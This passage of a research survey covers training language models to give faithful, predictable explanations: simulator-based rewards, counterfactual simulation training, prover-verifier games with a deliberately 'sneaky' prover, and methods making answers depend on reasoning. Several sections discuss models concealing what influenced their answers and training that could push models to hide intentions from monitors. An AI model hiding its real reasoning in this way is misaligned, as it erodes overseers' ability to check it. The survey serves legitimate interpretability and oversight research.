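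They are most concerned about combining such a reward with others. If developers reward faithfulness and human approval together, a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where its real reasons would put people off. On commonsense questions, an accurate model's real reasons usually seem sensible to people, so a faithful explanation is also plausible. All the training results above come from roughly this kind of task.

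## Training explanations to help a reader predict the model

An explanation can include the right factors and still give a reader little help in predicting what the model will do next. Developers can address this by rewarding explanations that help a reader predict the model's answers to other questions. This might improve both faithfulness and plausibility, because even a sensible explanation would get little reward if it didn't match the model's behaviour or if readers couldn't follow it.

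There are reasons to doubt this. People can understand an explanation and use it to predict what the model will do without finding it convincing. Also, the reader during training is almost always another language model, which may draw different conclusions from the text than a person would.

### Convincing explanations and correct predictions

Chen and colleagues describe a plausible explanation that would lead a reader to mispredict the model. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that BLTs contain bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

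In their main test, language models wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and people worked out which answer the explanation implied. The original questions came from StrategyQA, where each yes-or-no question requires several facts. GPT-4's actual answers matched these predictions 81.1% of the time for chains of thought and 83.9% of the time for post-hoc explanations. In the 2024 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also had people explain their own answers and then answer follow-up questions. The human answers matched the predictions 91.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same examples.

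Precision and plausibility were almost uncorrelated (0.012). Raters agreed moderately about plausibility (0.388), so disagreement among them does not explain this result. Noise in the precision scores might explain some of it. The explanation implied an answer to only about six in ten follow-up questions, so each score is based on very few cases, and the study could have missed a modest relationship.

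Chen and colleagues did not test whether training on human approval changes precision. As an alternative to such training, they suggest rewarding explanations based on how well the simulator, a person or model, makes predictions from them.

### Early training and the problem of leaked answers

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had already tried a version of this. Their simulator predicted the model's answer to the same question that the explanation was about, so an explanation could succeed simply by stating the answer. They call this leakage. To adjust for it, they separate explanations that give the answer away on their own from those that don't. Within each group they measure how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy, and then they average the two groups equally:

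$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy by 10 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 6 points, but the adjusted score is 0.

The researchers trained small models to write explanations that helped a simulator predict the answer, penalizing explanations that let it do so without seeing the question. With the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in the score was statistically significant. On SNLI, one model's score rose from −15.8 to −10.1, so its explanations still made the simulator worse. Accuracy did not change significantly, though it fell by as much as 3.4 points, on commonsense questions. Word overlap with human explanations fell in all four cases.

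Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate explanations from people and from models without this extra training. Leakage predicted the ratings best, and the ratings did not follow the adjusted score. On SNLI, leaking explanations averaged 3.21 out of 5 and the others averaged 3.02. A penalty for leakage might therefore make explanations slightly less appealing, but nobody collected ratings of explanations from models trained with the penalty.

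The first three authors also took the simulator's role on 600 examples. People were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by an average of about 13 points. The researchers warn that training an explainer and a simulator together may widen this gap, since the two can start using language in ways that people don't.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

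Hase and Potts changed both parts of this design. In Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), the simulator predicts the answer to a different question, and it is an existing language model that does not learn alongside the explainer. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers make a pair of questions. In the cue setting, the first question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the second is the same question without it. In the generic setting, a language model writes a related question. One pair asks which organisms appear first after a forest fire and which appear last.
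2. The model answers both questions, writing a chain of thought each time.
3. The simulator reads the first question with its reasoning and answer, then predicts the answer to the second. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, for comparison.
4. If the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. For cues, the rewriting instructions ask for an explicit statement of the cue's influence.
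5. The model trains on the successful and failed reasoning, and the process repeats for up to six rounds.

The training minimizes this loss:

$$L = -R\log p(\text{good}) - \lambda R\log\left(1 - p(\text{bad}) + \epsilon\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model writes a given piece of reasoning and its answer. The first term shrinks as the good example becomes more likely, and the second as the bad one becomes less likely. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, which gives the bad examples less influence. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. The weight *R* is 5 when the reasoning changed whether the simulator was right.

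Simulators rarely guess that a cue changed an answer unless the reasoning mentions it, so most of the heavily weighted examples are ones where the cue did change the answer. Training on them teaches the model to disclose the cue's influence, but also to follow the cue. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate of influence roughly constant in large models, and they report that higher values can raise it. A developer who increased the weight to get more disclosure could therefore also make the model easier to sway.

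CST reruns the model in every round, so it avoids the outdated labels that complicate Cheah and colleagues' results. A related method invents reasoning for other questions that is consistent with the model's original explanation, then fine-tunes the model on it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, treats Hase and Potts's test as another form of the same idea.

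### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

In the cue setting, CST raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The simulator did no better than before when it couldn't see the reasoning, so the improvement came from the reasoning text. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false positives stayed below 3%. Those rates imply a G-mean gain of at least 57 points, more than the reported maximum of 48, so the figures may come from different runs.

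CST also worked on datasets that the model had not trained on, but it did much less for cues that argue against an answer:

| Test | Model | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, after training on MMLU | gpt-oss-20b | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| Medical exams, after training on MMLU | gpt-oss-20b | 24.7% | 71.8% |
| MMLU, cues for an answer | Qwen3-235B | 34% | 72% |
| MMLU, cues against an answer | Qwen3-235B | 53% | 57% |

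Some cues counted against an answer, such as a fake programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect. The model learned to handle such cues perfectly on its training questions, but the skill barely carried over to new ones. Hase and Potts connect this with earlier evidence that language models handle negation poorly.

Describing the simulation test to the model in a prompt was much less effective than training. A detailed prompt raised the G-mean of Qwen3-235B by about 11 points, while CST raised it by about 36.

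On generic questions, CST raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and better explanations were not always the reason. On everyday ethics and law, the simulator improved even without seeing the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more predictable. The reasoning's contribution rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. There was no gain on MMLU.

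In one successful case, the question described a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground. The model answered that this did not imply he was hiking, and its original reasoning was that he might be on a street. The simulator therefore predicted a different answer when the question was changed to put him on a mountain trail, but the model's answer stayed the same. After training, the reasoning was instead that he could just be standing, which led the simulator to the right prediction.

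To write that sort of explanation, a model has to anticipate what the reader will need to know. This is easy when the question contains a cue, because the cue is what the model should mention. Hase and Potts tested a harder version by putting the cue only in the second question, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss. It might write about a marked answer when the second question contained a professor's opinion. Hase and Potts also found that training on questions with cues did not transfer to generic questions, nor did training on generic questions transfer to questions with cues.

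### Accuracy and length

CST usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Hase and Potts suspect that adding a reward for correct answers would easily reduce this loss, but they did not test it. In a separate experiment, they trained gpt-oss-120b on school science questions and tested it on harder science and mathematics questions, where accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1%. G-mean rose from 61.3% to 83.7% in the same experiment, which shows that a large gain in disclosure does not have to damage reasoning.

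These losses are far smaller than the worst ones in Doi and colleagues' study of one-word and one-sentence explanations. CST may protect accuracy because the model trains on full reasoning in its own style and on many of its own answers to the second questions, which Hase and Potts added to keep those answers stable.

The length of the chain of thought depended on how the researchers obtained good examples. Reinforcement learning alone, which chose among eight attempts, lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, the average was 133. Rewriting also generalized better, with a G-mean of 81% on unfamiliar cues compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning alone, and it was at least five times faster. Longer text may have helped the simulator, but a model does not need it to disclose a cue. For generic questions, rewriting succeeded only 70–80% of the time,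 so Hase and Potts combined it with 16 attempts per question.

### Candour and persuasiveness

In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it for the morning, and adds that they think the answer is no. The model, gpt-oss-120b, answers no, but it answers yes when the user's opinion is removed. Before training, the model reasoned that the act was minor and perhaps rude, and did not mention that the user's opinion had changed its answer.

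After training, the model argues that eating the donut was inconsiderate and says it would answer yes. It then adds, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and answers no. The simulator can now predict what the model would answer without the cue.

The new text is a much weaker argument for the answer, since nearly all of its reasons support the opposite conclusion. But it is easy to believe as an account of the model's behaviour, because people also defer to each other against their own judgement. Raters would probably prefer the old text if they judged whether the reasons support the answer, but might prefer the new one if they judged whether the model was being open about itself. Hase and Potts did not collect human ratings, so this is a guess.

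A less persuasive explanation is useful when the answer is wrong. In a physics example, a note in the question marks a wrong option as correct. The trained model works out the right answer, writes that the note's answer "seems wrong physically", and chooses the note's answer anyway. This gives a reader good reason to reject the model's choice. Most cues in the study (80%) pointed to wrong options, so explanations this open would often help a reader decide whether to trust the model.

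Training can also lead a model to argue for a wrong answer before giving the right one. In a law question, a man sets fire to waste paper in a restaurant bathroom so that he can leave without paying. Option A says he is guilty of arson because he set the fire for an unlawful purpose, and option B says he is guilty because he was reckless about damage to the building. Qwen3-235B switches from A to B when given a professor's opinion. Before training, it defends B by arguing that recklessness can count as malice. After training, it argues for A and then defers to the professor. Hase and Potts describe its argument for A as correct, but recklessness is normally enough for malice in arson, so B is probably the right answer. The trained explanation would help a reader understand the model better, but the original would be more useful for understanding the law.

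### What explanations already achieve without this training

Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that cue tests are becoming less useful because the strongest models follow planted cues less readily. They note that Anthropic retired its cue test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they are right, CST's largest gains come from a kind of influence that matters less in newer models. Its gains on ordinary related questions are small.

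Their alternative, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, uses real records. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer, after which five language models predict its answer for another patient who differs in at most two features. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

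The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the predictors' error that the explanation removes. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, none of which had trained on this measure, the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Some of a model's answers vary at random, which limits how well anyone can predict them, but the explanations for Qwen3-32B achieved 35.6%, well below the estimated ceiling of 77.8%. The benefit varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes records to 6.0% on dilemmas about which pedestrians a self-driving car should spare.

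In one of those dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. The principle was sensible but misleading, because GPT-5.2 swerved when the men and women changed places, killing the men again. Depending on the model, about 5–15% of explanations left every predictor wrong.

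Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped prediction more, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. The difference is evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, but the other families' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

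On these tasks, a sensible explanation is often a useful guide to the model, so plausibility and prediction do not seem to conflict strongly. But a model could earn much of a prediction reward by giving the reasons that any similar model would give. Mayne and colleagues propose their measure as a training reward. Comparing the trained model's explanations with outsiders' explanations would show whether training had improved self-knowledge or only the general quality of the reasons.

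### Whether people benefit as much as language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to StrategyQA questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use such cases to illustrate how an explanation can be persuasive without revealing what determines the model's next answer.

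Language models acting as judges gained much more from explanations. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker judge and about 15 for a stronger one. The judges could decline to make a prediction, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. When a judge and a person both predicted the answer to the same yes-or-no question, they agreed only about 60% of the time.

Chen and colleagues had found better agreement, with GPT-4 agreeing with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.486 against 0.504 on a scale that corrects for chance). However, their participants had passed an exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies. Hong and Roth's participants just guessed what the model would do, which is closer to how an ordinary user reads an explanation. A reward from a language-model simulator may therefore be a better measure of what a careful reader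 could infer than of what most readers will infer.

The effect of an explanation also depends on how strong the simulator is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines models trained to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post on the same research, reports that the models became much better at this, including in unfamiliar settings. But their open-ended written explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones, because the models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

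Those models were not trained on a simulator's success, so the result does not directly test CST. It does suggest a risk in training with a weak simulator, since confident errors could earn a reward that they would not earn with a stronger one. But strong simulators predict well without explanations, which leaves explanations less to add. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) excludes strong simulators from its tests for that reason.

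## Training the reasoning written before the answer

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, each step becomes input for the next, so a reward for how the steps look also affects how the model works out its answer. If the model has to use simpler methods or leave out its false starts so that a reader can follow, it may reach the right answer less often.

Hase and Potts trained models to disclose cues in the reasoning they write before answering, and accuracy usually fell by only 1 to 2 points. Accuracy falls more when researchers train the reasoning to be easy for a weaker reader to check, or train the answer to depend more heavily on the reasoning.

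### The prover-verifier game

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, because the model solved each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their judgment suffered most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

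To keep the solutions legible, the researchers used a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. A prompt tells the prover which of two roles to play. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. Each round has three steps:

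1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds, learning to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trains in both roles against this verifier, using reinforcement learning.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality. Ideally, the verifier would accept everything the helpful prover writes and reject every incorrect solution that any sneaky prover could find. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the game has these properties if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real models are more limited, so the proof doesn't guarantee that training will produce this outcome.

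The reward used in the main experiment helps explain why accuracy suffers. Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If *V′* is positive, the helpful prover earns *V′* for a correct solution and −*V′* for an incorrect one. Otherwise it gets −1, even if the solution is correct. Here is an invented batch of four:

| Helpful prover's solution | Verifier's score | *V′* | Reward |
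|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B, incorrect | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C, correct | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| D, incorrect | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Solution C is correct but gets a lower reward than solution B, which is wrong and slightly more convincing than average. Training therefore does little to reinforce a messy solution, even when the prover can't solve the problem any other way. The researchers deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness. They also tried the opposite priority, but the helpful and sneaky provers then developed distinct styles, so the verifier could probably tell them apart without checking the math.

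The main human test used 75 contractors and collected almost 16,000 judgments. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and substantially more accurate, but still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, a gap of about 20 points known as the legibility tax.

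Some of the gap may have little to do with legibility. The helpful and sneaky provers share the same weights, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that sharing weights caused the drop, in which case part of the gap comes from also training the model to write wrong solutions. They add that they could have stopped training the comparison model earlier, when it was less accurate but its solutions were easier to read.

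The accuracy lost by training for legibility also depends on the size of the verifier. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but people found the solutions hard to follow. When the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiment, training became unstable and the solutions were both inaccurate and illegible. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure. These results all come from one dataset of fairly easy problems, and the human test left out problems that a prover always got right or always got wrong.

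### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested a way around the tax, which was to let one model reason however it likes and train another to rewrite the result for people. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it and trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. A sneaky translator, which argues for wrong answers, takes the place of the sneaky prover. They tested the system on 1,024 grade-school math problems:

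| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

Translation reduced the number of correct answers by about one out of 1,024 questions. A small drop is expected because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which almost guarantees that translation preserves accuracy.

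The 22.3% figure is a poor estimate of the legibility tax. Kim and Lee note that their joint-training baseline had no chain of thought before its proof, which may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. They also stopped training it in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, while the translator trained for eight. Both systems used small, old models. Kirchner and colleagues' prover was already fairly good at these problems before the game began, whereas Llama-2 solved fewer than one in ten.

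Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples shows that shorter translations aren't always easier to check. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver works out that 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. An early translation includes both steps. By the eighth round, the translation includes the multiplication but omits the addition, and still gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator's final version has the same steps but gives the answer as 126, so a reader who looked only at the written steps might well prefer it to the correct one.

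Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% of their translations met this standard. They also prompt the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. If a solver picked its answer because of a note in the question, the translator could replace that reasoning with a clean derivation of the same answer, and the translation would still count as faithful. It would be a post-hoc explanation of another model's answer, and it could hide how the solver reached that answer.

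The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, which are 43% of the total on the test. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that, when the solver is wrong, even the faithful translator's objective is still to mislead the verifier. The reward they use in practice only partly discourages this, because a translation of a wrong answer loses points if it is more convincing than average but loses even more if it is less convincing.

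The separation therefore protects accuracy but may reduce faithfulness. An auditor can still read the solver's original reasoning, although training for correctness alone may have made it hard to follow. Leaving that reasoning alone may also be safer. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on a chain of thought could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

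The steps in a legible solution may not have produced the answer, so other researchers have tried to increase causal faithfulness, the degree to which the answer depends on the written steps.

More capable models often do worse on tests of whether their answers depend on their written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* reports that larger models relied less on their reasoning in most of the tasks studied. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, but they measured whether explanations mention what influenced the answer. Both findings can hold because a large model may be better at identifying what influenced it and also need written steps less.

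An early attempt to increase dependence changed only the prompt. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model break each question into simpler ones. To decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed and then compares the dates. In one version it does everything in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question. The researchers tested both on 1,200 questions, using a chat model with the same base as Claude 1.3:

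| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one text | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that change after a mistake is inserted | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

Factored decomposition made answers depend much more on the reasoning but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Both effects probably occur because the model answers each subquestion in a separate context, where the user's suggestion can't sway it but useful details from the original question are also unavailable. The researchers saw the model write subquestions that made no sense on their own, and sometimes repeat them without getting an answer. They thought training a model to decompose questions well might remove the tradeoff,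 but did not test this.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) introduces FRODO, a method that trains one small model to write the reasoning and another to read it and answer. The first learns by direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer correct reasoning to irrelevant reasoning or to reasoning that leads to a different answer. The second learns to give the right answer after correct reasoning and the corresponding wrong answer after incorrect reasoning. This discourages the second model from answering from the question alone.

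"Making Reasoning Matter", which introduced the FRODO training method, measures how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning. It calls this the indirect effect and calculates it as accuracy with the original reasoning minus accuracy with reasoning written for an altered question. For example, the model is asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan but is given reasoning about Neptune instead. If its answer depends on the reasoning, it should change from no to yes. On StrategyQA, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with FRODO had an indirect effect of 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning. Its accuracy was also higher, at 82.1% compared with 65.1%.

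FRODO raised both accuracy and the indirect effect of the reasoning on the answer, but dependence on the reasoning may have grown much less than the indirect effect suggests. A more accurate model has more correct answers to lose, so its indirect effect can grow even if it relies on the reasoning no more than before. Dividing each indirect effect by the corresponding accuracy gives about 49% both before and after FRODO. This check is rough because the indirect effects used reasoning written by GPT-4, while the accuracy figures used the small models' own.

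Removing parts of the method gives better evidence that faithfulness and accuracy can improve together. Without the training to follow incorrect reasoning, the indirect effect on StrategyQA fell from 39.9 to 34.6. In a smaller FRODO model, removing the same training reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 points over four datasets. These models started as weak reasoners and learned from reasoning written by GPT-3.5, so they probably had room to improve on both.

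For stronger models, following the written reasoning can conflict with correcting it. GPT-4 was more accurate than ChatGPT on grade-school math (81.1% against 70.1%), but its indirect effect was smaller (21.0 against 56.3 points). Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often recognized the altered steps as wrong and continued with correct ones. By this measure, GPT-4 ignored the reasoning in those cases, but a user who wants the right answer would welcome the correction.

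### How much of the loss comes from faithfulness?

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report a tradeoff in several settings. They scored each chain of thought by giving the model more and more of its steps and tracking the probability of its final answer. Reasoning scores highly if the probability stays low until late in the text. They then fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring examples of their own reasoning, and compared this with fine-tuning on correct answers alone. Each cell below gives accuracy, then faithfulness:

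| Model and dataset | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on its most faithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 56%, 0.23 | 75%, 0.23 | 55%, 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 64%, 0.30 | 83%, 0.35 | 63%, 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B, LogiQA | 38%, 0.41 | 44%, 0.65 | 45%, 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5, LogiQA | 47%, 0.40 | 38%, 0.38 | 43%, 0.51 |

Ley and colleagues say that training for faithfulness lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 20%. This matches the gap between Llama trained for faithfulness (55%) and Llama trained on correct answers (75%). But the faithfulness-trained model scored only one point below the untrained model, well within the margin of error. Its training examples included the model's own mistakes, while the other model was trained on correct answers, so the 20-point gap mostly reflects what the other model gained from seeing the right answers.

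The LogiQA results raise doubts about the faithfulness score itself. Llama's score rose most, from 0.41 to 0.65, after training on answers without any examples of reasoning. This training may have raised the score by lowering the model's confidence in its answer until it had processed most of its reasoning steps.

The researchers also tried two methods that don't change the model's weights. When they put examples of faithful reasoning in GPT-4's prompt, its faithfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 0.04 to 0.09 and its accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. GPT-4 did equally well on this dataset without any reasoning, so its starting faithfulness score was bound to be low. The researchers conclude that such examples cannot improve faithfulness without lowering accuracy. Their tables include an exception on LogiQA, where examples chosen for being both faithful and correct raised GPT-4's faithfulness from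 0.21 to 0.28 and its accuracy from 56% to 60%. The accuracy gain is within the margin of error.

The other method shifted Llama's internal activations in a direction associated with faithful reasoning. No setting improved both accuracy and faithfulness on both main datasets, and the best settings for one dataset did not carry over to the other.

### Varying the weight on correct answers

The clearest evidence of a tradeoff comes from Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*. Their method replaces one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact, rewritten in the same style, and lets the model continue from there. The faithfulness score is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

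$$s_i = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{original reasoning}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning with step } i \text{ replaced})$$

A score of 1 means that the replacement made the original answer about 2.7 times less likely. The model then trains on continuations in which the replacement had a large effect, together with correct final answers. By changing how much the answers count, the researchers produced a range of models. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on grade-school math:

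| Training | Faithfulness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.58 | 90% |
| Faithfulness, with full weight on answers | 1.33 | 86.7% |
| Faithfulness, with half weight on answers | 1.81 | 81.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 3.14 | 39.2% |

Each gain in faithfulness came with a loss of accuracy. The first step more than doubled the faithfulness score and lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while the last step lowered accuracy by over 40 points. Qwen3-4B lost much less accuracy, and still solved 76.7% of the problems after training for faithfulness alone.

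The researchers' choice of training data probably contributed to the loss. They discarded continuations that scored below 0.5, which they say typically ignored or corrected the replaced step. In most of the remaining continuations, an irrelevant statement led the model astray. Training on these teaches a model to follow its written steps even when they are wrong. The score may also have risen partly because the model became erratic, since an erratic model could change its answer after any restart. Restarting from the original step would show how often this happens.

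Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy for any model when training puts full weight on answers. However, Mistral-7B scored 41% on grade-school math, compared with 50% for the version trained only on answers, and the printed margins of error don't overlap. The same model gained 7 points on StrategyQA. Faithfulness also improved on tests that cut the reasoning short, so the gains in faithfulness were not limited to the kind of replacement used in training.

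*LIFT* adds a reward for correct answers to training for dependence. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, started from the opposite end, with the standard method of rewarding correct answers alone. They track how the probability of the final answer changes as the model reads more of its own reasoning:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

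CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. Here *T* is the length of the reasoning in tokens (words or pieces of words), and *p_k* is the probability of the final answer after the first *k* tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. If the probability of the final answer is 90% at the start and stays there, the CIR is 0. A high CIR means the answer becomes likely only near the end.

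A separate measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it can see the question. The researchers first remove any statement of the answer from the reasoning. Sufficiency is close to legibility, though Yu and colleagues note that reasoning with missing steps can still pass the test.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 puzzle-like tasks with a reward only for correct answers, CIR fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. In many cases the model didn't need the reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. On one task of rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

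Adding either measure to the reward usually raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers worried that a model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but they still found an improvement after removing restatements of the question.

On eight tasks with low scores, they also showed the model worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With 64 or 512 examples, CIR rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and final accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The model learned better methods from these examples as well as clearer reasoning, so the results don't isolate the effect of making the answer depend on the steps.

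Yu and colleagues may have avoided the large losses in *LIFT* because they kept the full reward for correct answers, or because their measure cuts the reasoning short instead of putting false statements into it. A model can need its own reasoning and still reject a bad step. But when CIR is used as a reward, a model could raise it just by getting worse at answering early. Comparing accuracy without reasoning before and after training would show whether this happened.

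Other recent work also finds that rewarding only correct answers does not keep a model's reasoning faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Han and colleagues in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning can raise reward while the model mostly fails to mention the shortcuts it uses. So a model can lose faithfulness without becoming more legible or plausible.

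### Why dependence is not a full account

An answer can depend entirely on reasoning that leaves out its real cause. For example, a user's suggested answer can lead the model to write a one-sided argument for it, which can then produce that answer. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass a test of dependence even though it does not mention the suggestion.

In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' results, a model that broke questions down within a single text gave answers that depended more on its written reasoning than with an ordinary chain of thought, but were also more vulnerable to an influence that the reasoning left out. Inserted mistakes changed its answer 28.7% of the time, compared with 9.6% for an ordinary chain of thought. A wrong suggestion from the user reduced its accuracy by 29.1 points, compared with 21.3, and the researchers never saw the model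 mention the suggestion.

Forcing the answer to come only from the stated reasoning does not fully solve this either. *CASE* (2026), for example, combines training with a mask that stops the model from attending to the question when it answers. The model still has access to the question while it reasons, so a cue in the question can shape the reasoning without being mentioned in it.

Readers also can't tell from the text whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues give the example of a question about whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic kind of dance music, at a funeral. Before and after training, Qwen3-4B correctly answered yes and gave nearly the same reasons, that the music is upbeat and funerals are somber. Replacing a step in the reasoning had no effect on the original model's answer, but it made the trained model's answer about 20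 times less likely. A reader would probably find the two explanations equally plausible, even though only the trained model's affected its answer.

A model that doesn't need written steps is harder to train to depend on them, because the training could mean making it worse at answering without them.

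## Training models to match human explanations

Most of the training methods so far compare an explanation with the model's own behaviour, which researchers have to measure again for every model. Human explanations take less work to use, because researchers can collect them once and reuse them for any number of models. People mark the words that justify a label or write out their reasons, and training rewards the model for giving similar explanations.

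Training a model to match human explanations can change how it makes decisions, or only how it explains them. Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive because it names a famous director, while people point to the words "great movie". After training, the classifier may base its decision on "great movie" as well, so highlighting those words is both plausible and faithful. But it may also keep using the director's name while its explanation highlights "great movie". The explanation matches the human one equally well in both cases, so they can't be distinguished by measuring agreement.

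### When only the explanation changes

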